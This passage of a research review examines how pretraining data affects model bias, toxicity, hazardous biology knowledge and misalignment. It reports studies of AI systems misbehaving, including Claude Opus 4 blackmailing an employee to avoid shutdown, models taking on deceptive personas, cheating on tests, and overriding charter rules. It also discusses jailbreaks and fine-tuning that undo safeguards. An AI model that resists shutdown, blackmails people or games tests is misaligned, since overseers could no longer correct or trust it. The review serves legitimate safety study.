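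Sun and colleagues argue that the post-trained model treated "black" as a colour, so its training against racism had no effect. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the biased share fell to 38.5%. In a smaller Llama model, they replaced the internal activity for "black" and "white" with activity recorded from a sentence about race, and bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

But if the model processed "black" as a colour, some of the measured effect may not be racial bias. Revolvers are often black, and many English phrases use "black" to mean something bad. The rise to 91.4% is therefore weak evidence that post-training makes racism worse. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), a study of two small Llama 3.2 models, found that open bias fell as post-training went on while hidden bias stayed roughly stable. That is closer to what Hofmann and colleagues found and is probably the safer conclusion.

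### Languages and dialects with little text

A shortage of text is enough to cause the third effect, even without hostile text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists how much of the data for well-known models was in languages other than English, excluding computer code.

| Model | Share in other languages |
|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 4% |
| GPT-3 | 7% |
| LaMDA (Google) | 10% |
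| PaLM (Google) | 22% |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 71% |

If 7% of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens were in languages other than English, those languages together supplied about 21 billion tokens. This figure is rough because the 7% may not have been measured in tokens. The range of languages in Common Corpus suggests that some of the shortage was a choice. The shares in the table are old, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed no language breakdown for the models that the 2025 transparency index scored.

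A model tends to perform worse in languages with fewer pages in its training data, but the drop is not proportional, because the model can apply some of what it learns in one language to another, as GPT-2's limited French suggests. A small share of the corpus is therefore a warning sign, but only tests in a language can show how well a model works for the people who speak it.

The same shortage affects dialects of English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites an audit that found African American English in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major corpora, partly because filters discard it. Kondapally and colleagues describe earlier work by Fleisig and colleagues, who wrote to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten dialects of English and found that the models understood some dialects less well and gave worse replies to them.

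Models also write African-American Vernacular English differently from its speakers. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) examined three models, including a Llama 3 assistant with 8 billion parameters. The Llama model used the habitual "be", which marks something that happens regularly, 14% as often as people did.

Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models were better at predicting text in African American English but showed stronger hidden stereotypes about the people who wrote it. A developer could therefore make a model work better for these users without reducing its bias against them.

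### What removing toxic text costs

One remedy for abuse is to remove toxic text before training. Longpre and colleagues tested this by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 with documents above various Perspective scores removed. They started with a copy of C4 that had not gone through the original word-list filter.

Filtering made the models less abusive but also worse at recognising abuse, which matters to any company that wants to use a model to moderate comments. The strictest filter kept 61% of the data and lowered the average question-answering score by 2.7%. Removing only the most toxic 2% made almost no difference to that score, while removing the least toxic 8% of documents instead raised it by 1.7%.

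Longpre and colleagues caution that the drop may come from having less data. But that is unlikely to explain all of it, because a quality filter that kept only 46% of the data still raised the average by 0.7%. Toxic documents were, on average, longer and of higher measured quality than the rest, so removing them also removed good writing. In The Pile, books stood out for their high quality but also for their profanity and sexual content. The quality filters also made models more likely to produce toxic text.

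The measured benefit of toxicity filtering may be somewhat overstated, because Longpre and colleagues used the Perspective classifier both to choose which documents to remove and to score much of the output. A filter that makes the same mistakes about dialect as Perspective would also remove harmless text in African American English, leaving models with even less of it to learn from.

### Keeping some of it

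*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that some toxic text is worth keeping because it makes a model easier to correct later. The team trained models of 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up as much as 25% of the data.

Li and colleagues reason that a model stores many more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that represent them must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j, where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity is rare in training, its direction may overlap heavily with that of a useful concept,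 in which case suppressing toxicity also damages the useful concept. In a toy model with four internal dimensions, entanglement fell as the team added training examples of a rare pattern.

They then tried four ways to make the language models less toxic. The first was an instruction to be respectful. The second and third were post-training methods, supervised fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse replies. The fourth was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text. The table gives average toxicity, from 0 to 100, on prompts from the ToxiGen test.

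| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan posts made the uncorrected model more toxic but every corrected version less toxic. When the posts made up more than about 10% of the training data, the advantage under steering shrank. The best result, 2.6, required strong steering, which also raised the model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23 (a rise in perplexity from about 14 to 25). Weak steering raised the loss only to 2.65.

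Developers of large models should be cautious about copying this. The models were small and were trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens, and the best share of toxic text may be very different at larger scale. The uncorrected model is also more abusive, which matters most if the developer releases it with open weights.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept the difficult subjects but rewrote the text. Classifiers scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the harmful ones. One page offering a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The worst documents were turned into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into lessons about why such requests are harmful.

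One study measured how often models complied with harmful requests, which is different from how often they produce abuse. After post-training for safety, all of the study's 1.7-billion-parameter models almost never complied. The researchers then trained them a little further on school maths problems, as a company adapting a model might, and tested them again.

| Pretraining text | Compliance after maths training |
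|---|---|
| Unfiltered for safety | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0 plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The above plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The above plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Adding a marker to harmful passages during pretraining, and having the model avoid text likely to lead to that marker, lowered the rate to about 8%. Maini and colleagues conclude that models need to meet harmful subjects to learn how to handle them. The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% modestly supports this, and some of the later improvement may come from showing the model many examples of the refusals it would need in the test.

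Longpre, Li, Maini and their colleagues measured different things, but none of their results suggest that deleting toxic text is enough by itself. Rewriting toxic text looks better than adding raw abuse, because rewriting also made the pretrained model safer. Before post-training, Maini and colleagues' model complied with 11% of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for the standard model.

### How far post-training reaches

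Post-training works well against abusive output in ordinary use. A company that runs an assistant on its own computers can keep the correction in place and add further checks. The maths experiment suggests that the correction is much less secure in an open-weight model, because a user can undo part of it unintentionally.

Post-training hides stereotypes more than it removes them, partly because it teaches models to recognise certain kinds of question. Kumar and colleagues gave seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, sentences in which they had to fill in a racial group. The models refused 13.6% of the time when the description was negative and 3.4% when it was positive. When they answered, they nearly always chose the stereotype, partly because the format offered only a few groups. The study's figures fit poorly with its claim that models resist stereotypes when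 a question is obviously about bias. GPT-5.4-mini chose the stereotype every time it answered a direct question about which group should get a job or a resource, but only 57% of the time when it completed sentences, a less obvious test of bias.

Developers could train models against hidden stereotypes directly, but the first attempts have had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. The gap shrank for about half the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but when it compared them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Instructions have not solved the problem either. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), telling Claude Haiku to act as an unbiased analyst left a gap of 0.67 points between the dialects. Telling it to reason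 step by step lowered the bias scores for both dialects but left a gap of 0.68.

Post-training can do least about missing text. It can teach a model to answer politely in a language, but the examples that people write for it are far too few to replace billions of missing words. It can also add to the problem. Developers often use a reward model, a program trained on people's preferences, to score an assistant's replies during post-training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately for African American English than for mainstream white English. They often gave text in the dialect lower scores, and gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American English. Serving these users better would therefore require both more of their writing in the corpus and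 reward models that do not penalise it.

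## Dangerous technical knowledge

Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that people can use for good or harm. Research on how a virus spreads can help doctors prepare for an epidemic, but it might also help someone cause one. Web corpora contain a lot of such material because scientists publish their results. Science publishers and patent sites were among the largest sources in C4, and quality filters that favour educational writing tend to keep this kind of text.

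A model can also gather information scattered across thousands of papers and explain it to a beginner. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Developers usually deal with dangerous technical knowledge in post-training, by teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the knowledge, and a jailbreak or further training can bring it out. Neither can bring out knowledge the model never learned. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* gives the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb, which is unlikely to be much help to a bomber even if it never refuses. The difference between refusing and not knowing matters most for open-weight models,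 because developers cannot monitor how people use them or recall the copies.

### Training a model without the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, mostly web text from DataComp-LM. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on versions from which they had removed certain biology content.

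In place of real weapons knowledge, the team used the subject matter of WMDP-Bio as a proxy. WMDP-Bio is a public multiple-choice test, written by experts, on biology that is related to such weapons but harmless in itself.

Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of about 6,000 terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the proxy topics. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass. In the second stage, a small classifier processes the rest and identifies which to remove. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the work, reports that the filter screened more than 400 million documents. This added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, because looking up words takes little computation and the classifier processes so few of the documents.

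For the first 500 billion tokens of the actual training runs, the team removed every document the word list caught, or 8.4% of documents, because they preferred removing too much to missing something. They used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, where the two stages together removed 5% of documents.

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, while random guessing would give 25%. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity on dangerous topics, lowered the score further.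 Filtering and circuit breaking each had at most a minor effect on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of text on the proxy topics, over 10,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with post-training safeguards, which in earlier work had typically failed within several hundred steps. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

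Ten thousand steps is still not many for a determined attacker. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think the text would be harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and collecting dangerous material would take more expertise than collecting a harmless proxy. If they are right, the filter protects against people who lack the expertise to assemble a good training set, but does little against anyone who already has such a set.

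### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and asked models the questions with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models bad at using the abstract, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

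The researchers reply that someone who can find the right paper has less need of a model. This is true when the person needs a single fact from an abstract. It is less convincing when an assistant can run dozens of searches by itself, read the results and explain how they fit together, which today's agents can do but the 6.9-billion-parameter models could not.

Besides filtering, the researchers tried to misinform the models by adding documents with false biology to the last phase of training. This failed and often raised the filtered models' scores on the proxy test, perhaps because any text on the subject made them better at guessing.

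### Facts and habits

These results seem to conflict with those on toxic text. Li, Maini and their colleagues found that removing abuse from the training data could make a model harder to correct afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues found that Maini's filtered models were not consistently more resistant to further training than unfiltered ones.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of what the filter removes. Abuse takes no special knowledge, so a model can produce it from words that also appear in harmless text. A technical fact is precise and comes from few documents, and a model trained on none of them cannot easily produce it. No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly, but it accounts for both sets of results. It also implies that the success of filtering in biology is no reason to expect filtering to work on insults or prejudice.

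### Filtering tokens instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data, because filtering whole documents means either discarding the rest of a document along with one dangerous paragraph or keeping both. There was reason to think that short passages matter, since GPT-2, on which Radford had led the work, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

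The researchers chose to remove medical knowledge and preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. To label the text, they used features inside an existing model that respond to medical content. They marked whole phrases, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count as medical, not just "catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus. In one version, the new model received the medical tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. In the other, the researchers replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

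Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the result. They measured the effect as a slowdown, by asking how much less computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = computing used for the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss.

For the largest model, replacing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, and removing documents caused one of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size. Even the larger slowdown corresponds to a much smaller proportional increase in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. For example, if ten times the compute lowered loss by 10%, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 50% higher.

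The practical tests still show a large effect. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria when asked an open question about health. Scores in science and other subjects stayed about the same, apart from a slight drop in biology.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject filtered out of its training data. They trained the chat versions to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model, which was trained with placeholders, refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token filtering helps because the model only has to distinguish familiar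 words from unfamiliar ones. If so, the model should have difficulty distinguishing between two removed subjects, and in their tests it did have trouble separating neurology from infectious disease.

### Protein models

The latest evidence on scale comes from models that are not trained on web text. A protein language model treats the amino acids in a protein as tokens and learns to fill in hidden ones. Biologists use such models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them with open weights. As a precaution, they excluded many viruses from the training data of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open.

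Maiwald and colleagues tested how well this precaution works by training models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on a public protein database, with and without viral proteins. The widest filter removed viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries.

As in the work on medicine, the filter's effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins it rose by 0.23 either way. Retroviruses accounted for most of the filter's effect, and they were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the largest filtered model predicted the effects of mutations less accurately than the unfiltered one. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so some differences between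 sizes may be due to chance.

Further training on the missing proteins undid the protection, restoring the largest model's performance for only $47–79 of computing. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. But viral sequences are mostly in public archives, so an attacker would not face the shortage of text that O'Brien and colleagues rely on. How long a filter's protection lasts therefore depends a good deal on how easy the removed data are to find.

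### What developers say they filter

By August 2025 Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues point out that none of them said precisely what they had removed, how much, by what method, or how they had checked the result.

OpenAI was relatively specific about the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released that month. It filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", using filters it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, adds that the company roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets in training.

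*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic, describes an experiment in which researchers used a classifier to score documents for weapons-related content, removed those above a threshold and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. This model scored 30.8% on a test of harmful knowledge, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. Since guessing would give 25%, filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance (2.9 of 8.7 points), with no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. The unfiltered model scored little above chance, so the experiment is weaker evidence about models that would do well on the test.

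Documents from 2026 are vaguer. In its account of training data, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions only one purpose of filtering, which is to reduce personal information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published to comply with EU law, describes the text as "filtered for quality and safety" and lists methods for removing illegal content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also describes steps against illegal content and does not mention weapons knowledge. Nearly all the biology in question is legal to publish, so a filter for illegal content would leave it in.

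Both companies may well filter for hazards without saying so, since the EU template does not require them to report it. But outsiders cannot tell whether the filters OpenAI used in 2025 are still in place, or whether Anthropic used its experimental filter on a released model of this generation. Developers have a safety reason to keep the removed text secret, as O'Brien and colleagues did, but not to withhold the share of documents removed or the effect on test results, which researchers have published for their experimental models.

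### The cost to science

Scientists and doctors need dual-use knowledge most. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did most of its damage in ordinary chemistry and biology. O'Brien and colleagues limited such damage by replacing removed documents in the last phase of training with biology documents that the classifier had approved. But their test of harmless biology used high-school and college questions and left out virology, which overlapped too much with the proxy topics. It was therefore not designed to measure the gaps that a virologist would be among the first to notice.

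A company that keeps its model on its own computers could offer a filtered version to the public and a complete one to vetted researchers. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, and conclude that a developer could add the missing text later at reasonable cost instead of training twice. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users' models access to a restricted library. This would take advantage of a filtered model's ability to use dangerous information supplied to it, which is otherwise a weakness. Neither arrangement would work for open-weight models, because anyone who obtained the complete version could pass it on.

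### Mistakes in the filter

Classifiers miss some harmful documents and flag some harmless ones, and tests on artificial examples can hide these errors. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier on documents written by a language model for the test. The best was a large model given written instructions. It was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so they used it to recheck the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. With this second check, filtering no longer reduced harmful knowledge, probably because real web pages look different from the artificial documents.

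When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's labels, even a slight increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Setting the classifier to remove anything remotely suspicious compensated for some of this, but made the model weaker overall. With enough computing power, a larger model can relearn most of the harmless material from the remaining data, so this approach suits a rich developer better than a small one.

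### Working out what is missing

A very capable model might infer the missing knowledge from the rest of science, since human researchers once had to work it out. It might also learn a lot from the few documents that filtering misses. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the benefit of filtering could shrink again in models much larger than theirs.

Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, all of which the filter allowed. The model also improved on viral proteins, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered one stayed behind it.

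Filtering training data is probably least effective against hacking. Anthropic wrote that the skill at cyberattacks of Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, "likely emerges from its general capabilities" and not from targeted training. A developer could hardly remove the data behind that skill without also removing material on programming.

So far, though, filtering has had a stronger effect on larger models. Maiwald and colleagues cite a study by Roland and colleagues that found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. The best public models are much larger, and nobody has published the same comparison for one of them. Rathi and Radford add that a model that has to reason its way to a dangerous answer will write out many steps, which gives a monitoring program more chances to catch it, though this helps only where somebody is monitoring.

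### A tool for censors

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that AI safety techniques could also be used for censorship. For example, a method that removes knowledge of pathogens could also remove knowledge of a massacre. They regard filtering data before training as the most far-reaching of these techniques, because a model cannot produce information it never saw unless someone supplies it later. Users can see a refusal and sometimes get round it, but if they ask about an event missing from the training data, they may get no sign that anything is missing.

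Ball and Hackemann's evidence comes mainly from China. According to press reports they cite, Chinese companies remove "problematic" information from training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords, and the Communist Party's newspaper has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training. Censorship of the public web has a similar effect on models whose developers never intended it. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text had already passed through the censors.

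Ball and Hackemann also give reasons to think the danger is smaller. Filtering requires training a model from scratch, which only rich companies and states can afford, and hidden instructions or post-training are cheaper ways to slant a model's answers. A government can also ban foreign models. They want safety research to continue, and they ask for independent audits, tests that reveal what a model suppresses, and enough competing models that people can switch.

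The Chinese filtering they describe was under way by 2024, before the experiments on hazardous biology appeared, and keyword lists are much older than either. Research on hazard filters therefore did not give censors the idea of filtering, but it could give them better classifiers, which can recognise a viewpoint rather than just match a name. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about facts and habits, an obscure event would be easier to erase than a widely discussed one or a general political attitude, because fewer documents mention it.

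The objection is more persuasive against secret filters than against filters in general. If a developer says only that its filter is for "safety", the public cannot tell whether it removed weapons research, political criticism or both. An independent auditor could check this by reviewing the filter's categories and a sample of the removed documents, without publishing the dangerous text.

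## What models learn from writing about AI

The web contains novels about murderous computers, news reports of chatbots that lied, and research papers on how an AI system might deceive the people testing it. Some researchers suspect that a model trained on enough of this text will behave like the AI systems described in it. They call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what a model's developers and users intend.

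The usual reference for the idea is TurnTrout (2025), *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, a post by Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. That post, along with essays by Joe Carlsmith and the pseudonymous bloggers Janus and nostalgebraist, inspired the main experiment on the subject.

A chatbot works by predicting what an AI assistant would write next, and those predictions depend partly on how AI systems behave in the training text. If those systems mostly scheme, scheming becomes a more likely continuation. Knowing about misbehaviour is not enough to cause concern, because a model has to know what blackmail is to refuse to help with it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a harmless example of training text shaping a chatbot's behaviour. Researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin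 chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When a prompt then told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

Something similar happened in a commercial model, Claude 4. According to Transformer, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because its data included published transcripts from Anthropic's own research on deception. Anthropic needed extra measures to remove the persona. Turner still called the wider problem "pretty hypothetical". Models do misbehave in ways that people had predicted online, but this may be because the predictions were right, or because researchers look only for the behaviour they expect.

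### The "Alignment Pretraining" experiment

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. It compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens, that differed mainly in what they had read about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the team used a word list to remove most documents about AI, along with those about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

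To score the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. In one question, a model designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which a model picks the bad option, averaged over eight versions of the prompt that include both answer orders.

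The nearly 15 million added documents were mock research papers, news stories, film plots and similar texts. They described AI systems in situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks, so that it could test whether the effect spread to them.

| Pretraining text | Score, questions with matching documents | Score, other questions |
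|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a large effect, even on questions without matching documents. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that answered at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% could reflect little more than a weaker preference either way, and there was no rise on questions without matching documents. The drop after filtering is better evidence that ordinary web text does harm. But the filter also removed neutral writing about AI, so the comparison does not show which kind of text was responsible.

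All four models then received the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples scored 9% for misalignment and the ordinary one 34%. The model with bad examples also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Li and colleagues similarly found that some 4chan posts in pretraining made a model easier to correct. According to an early summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, further training on harmless data moved the models back towards their scores from before post-training.

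Developers could use this method without starting from scratch. Adding good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining gave a score of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% for adding ten times as many throughout pretraining. However, average scores on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

The test is the main weakness. The added documents describe an AI that considers a bad action and then takes or rejects it, which closely resembles the choice in the test questions. Even the questions without matching documents had the same author and format as the others. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting badly with real tools over many steps, which models this small can't do anyway. The team trained only one model per condition. Their post-training left out reinforcement learning on hard problems, a stage developers now rely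 on heavily, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever succeeds.

### What developers found in 2026

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* filled several of these gaps. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good examples and another on the same number of tokens of their bad examples. They then trained both copies, and a third copy trained on neither set, to reason about mathematics and code. They left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the examples.

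On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models came out in the expected order, though closer together. That order did not hold on more realistic tests. In conversations, the models trained on good and bad examples behaved about equally well on most measures, and both did at least as well as the third model. The model trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being, while the one trained on good examples did better on a blackmail test. On tests of agents, such as coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the three did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of example may make misalignment more salient to a model, which would help it learn good behaviour later. It also says that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

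Anthropic reached a much more positive conclusion two months later. It had been studying a fictional scenario in which an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that an employee who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in up to 96% of runs. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company's explanation that the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Next Web (2026) took this to mean that Claude had recognised a familiar plot and followed it.

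*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) presents the evidence for that explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, so it did not cover an agent with access to email. The researchers think the model relied instead on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In a related test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers then trained experimental models on stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. None of this text was about blackmail, but training on the largest version of it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that started with this advantage kept it through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

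This shows that a developer can reduce bad behaviour with better stories. It is still unclear whether bad stories caused the behaviour, because nobody trained a Claude model without them. In one transcript, the model reasons that being shut down would prevent it from carrying out its assigned goal, which it could have worked out without any science fiction.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter public version, reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has resorted to blackmail in this test. The result means little for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic had trained that model on scenarios much like the test. Training on documents was only one part of the remedy. Training on just 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas reduced misalignment on three such tests from 22% to about 3%.

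Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that finetuning Gemini 3 Flash on documents about Gemini's good character helped on most of its safety tests, but not all. The team had earlier spent many weeks on attempts that brought no benefit and often made the model less capable.

Differences in method may explain why OpenAI's and Anthropic's results seem to conflict. OpenAI used short scenarios in which an AI picks one of two actions, then trained the model on maths and code. Anthropic used richer accounts of a character and its reasons, then trained the model towards the same values. Such documents may affect a model's behaviour mainly when later training promotes the same values.

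### When a model's words and actions differ

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this in an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can either follow a charter, which ranks crews by rules that ignore price, or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then showed it 8,192 worked examples in which the charter's top-ranked crew was also the cheapest.

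When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on first. But when Baines and colleagues changed only 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour the cheapest crew, their model followed the charter just 13% of the time.

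The altered model could still recall the charter, and its answers expressed a preference for rules over profit about as often as before, so asking only about its values would not have revealed the change. In another version, which used reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew.

The charter documents also had only a partial effect on rules that the later worked examples never covered, raising the model's compliance with them from 19% to 53%. The game is artificial, the team ran most conditions once, and its methods may be worse than the companies' own.

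Two of the companies found that models could learn to describe a character without consistently adopting it. Google DeepMind's models could list their intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues' models gave different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs than when asked about their own.

### How much ordinary web text matters

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining text has little influence on a finished model's values. The group has a stake in the question because it wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI turns against people. It points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be rather than like the Terminator. It also cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which fake documents describing Claude as a habitual cheat made the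 model cheat more, but fairly simple post-training removed most of the effect. Developers are using a growing share of their computing power for post-training, so the group expects pretraining to matter even less in future.

The opposing view is that post-training is more fragile than pretraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues in which further training quickly erased habits from earlier fine-tuning but not those from pretraining. The two sides disagree most about situations that post-training never covered. The older habits seem to have mattered in one of these, Anthropic's blackmail test, but not in OpenAI's agent tests, which were also unlike the documents. So far, the case that developers can improve behaviour with well-chosen text is much stronger than the case that the web's existing stories make released models dangerous.

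### Removing, adding and labelling text

Developers could remove writing about badly behaved AI. Tice and colleagues' filter reduced misalignment, but it flagged about one document in eleven. Removing single passages, as Rathi and Radford did with medical text, would waste less data. Writing in Transformer, Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, proposes leaving out only descriptions of the security measures people use against AI. A model trying to evade them would have to work out how, and might make a mistake that gave it away. This is closer to filtering hazardous biology, because it targets facts rather than attitudes.

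A comment on *Alignment Pretraining* objects to broader removal because the removed text would include most of what a model could use to judge an AI's conduct. For example, if faulty training rewards a model for cheating, a model that has read nothing about reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating) has less basis for recognising the problem and correcting itself.

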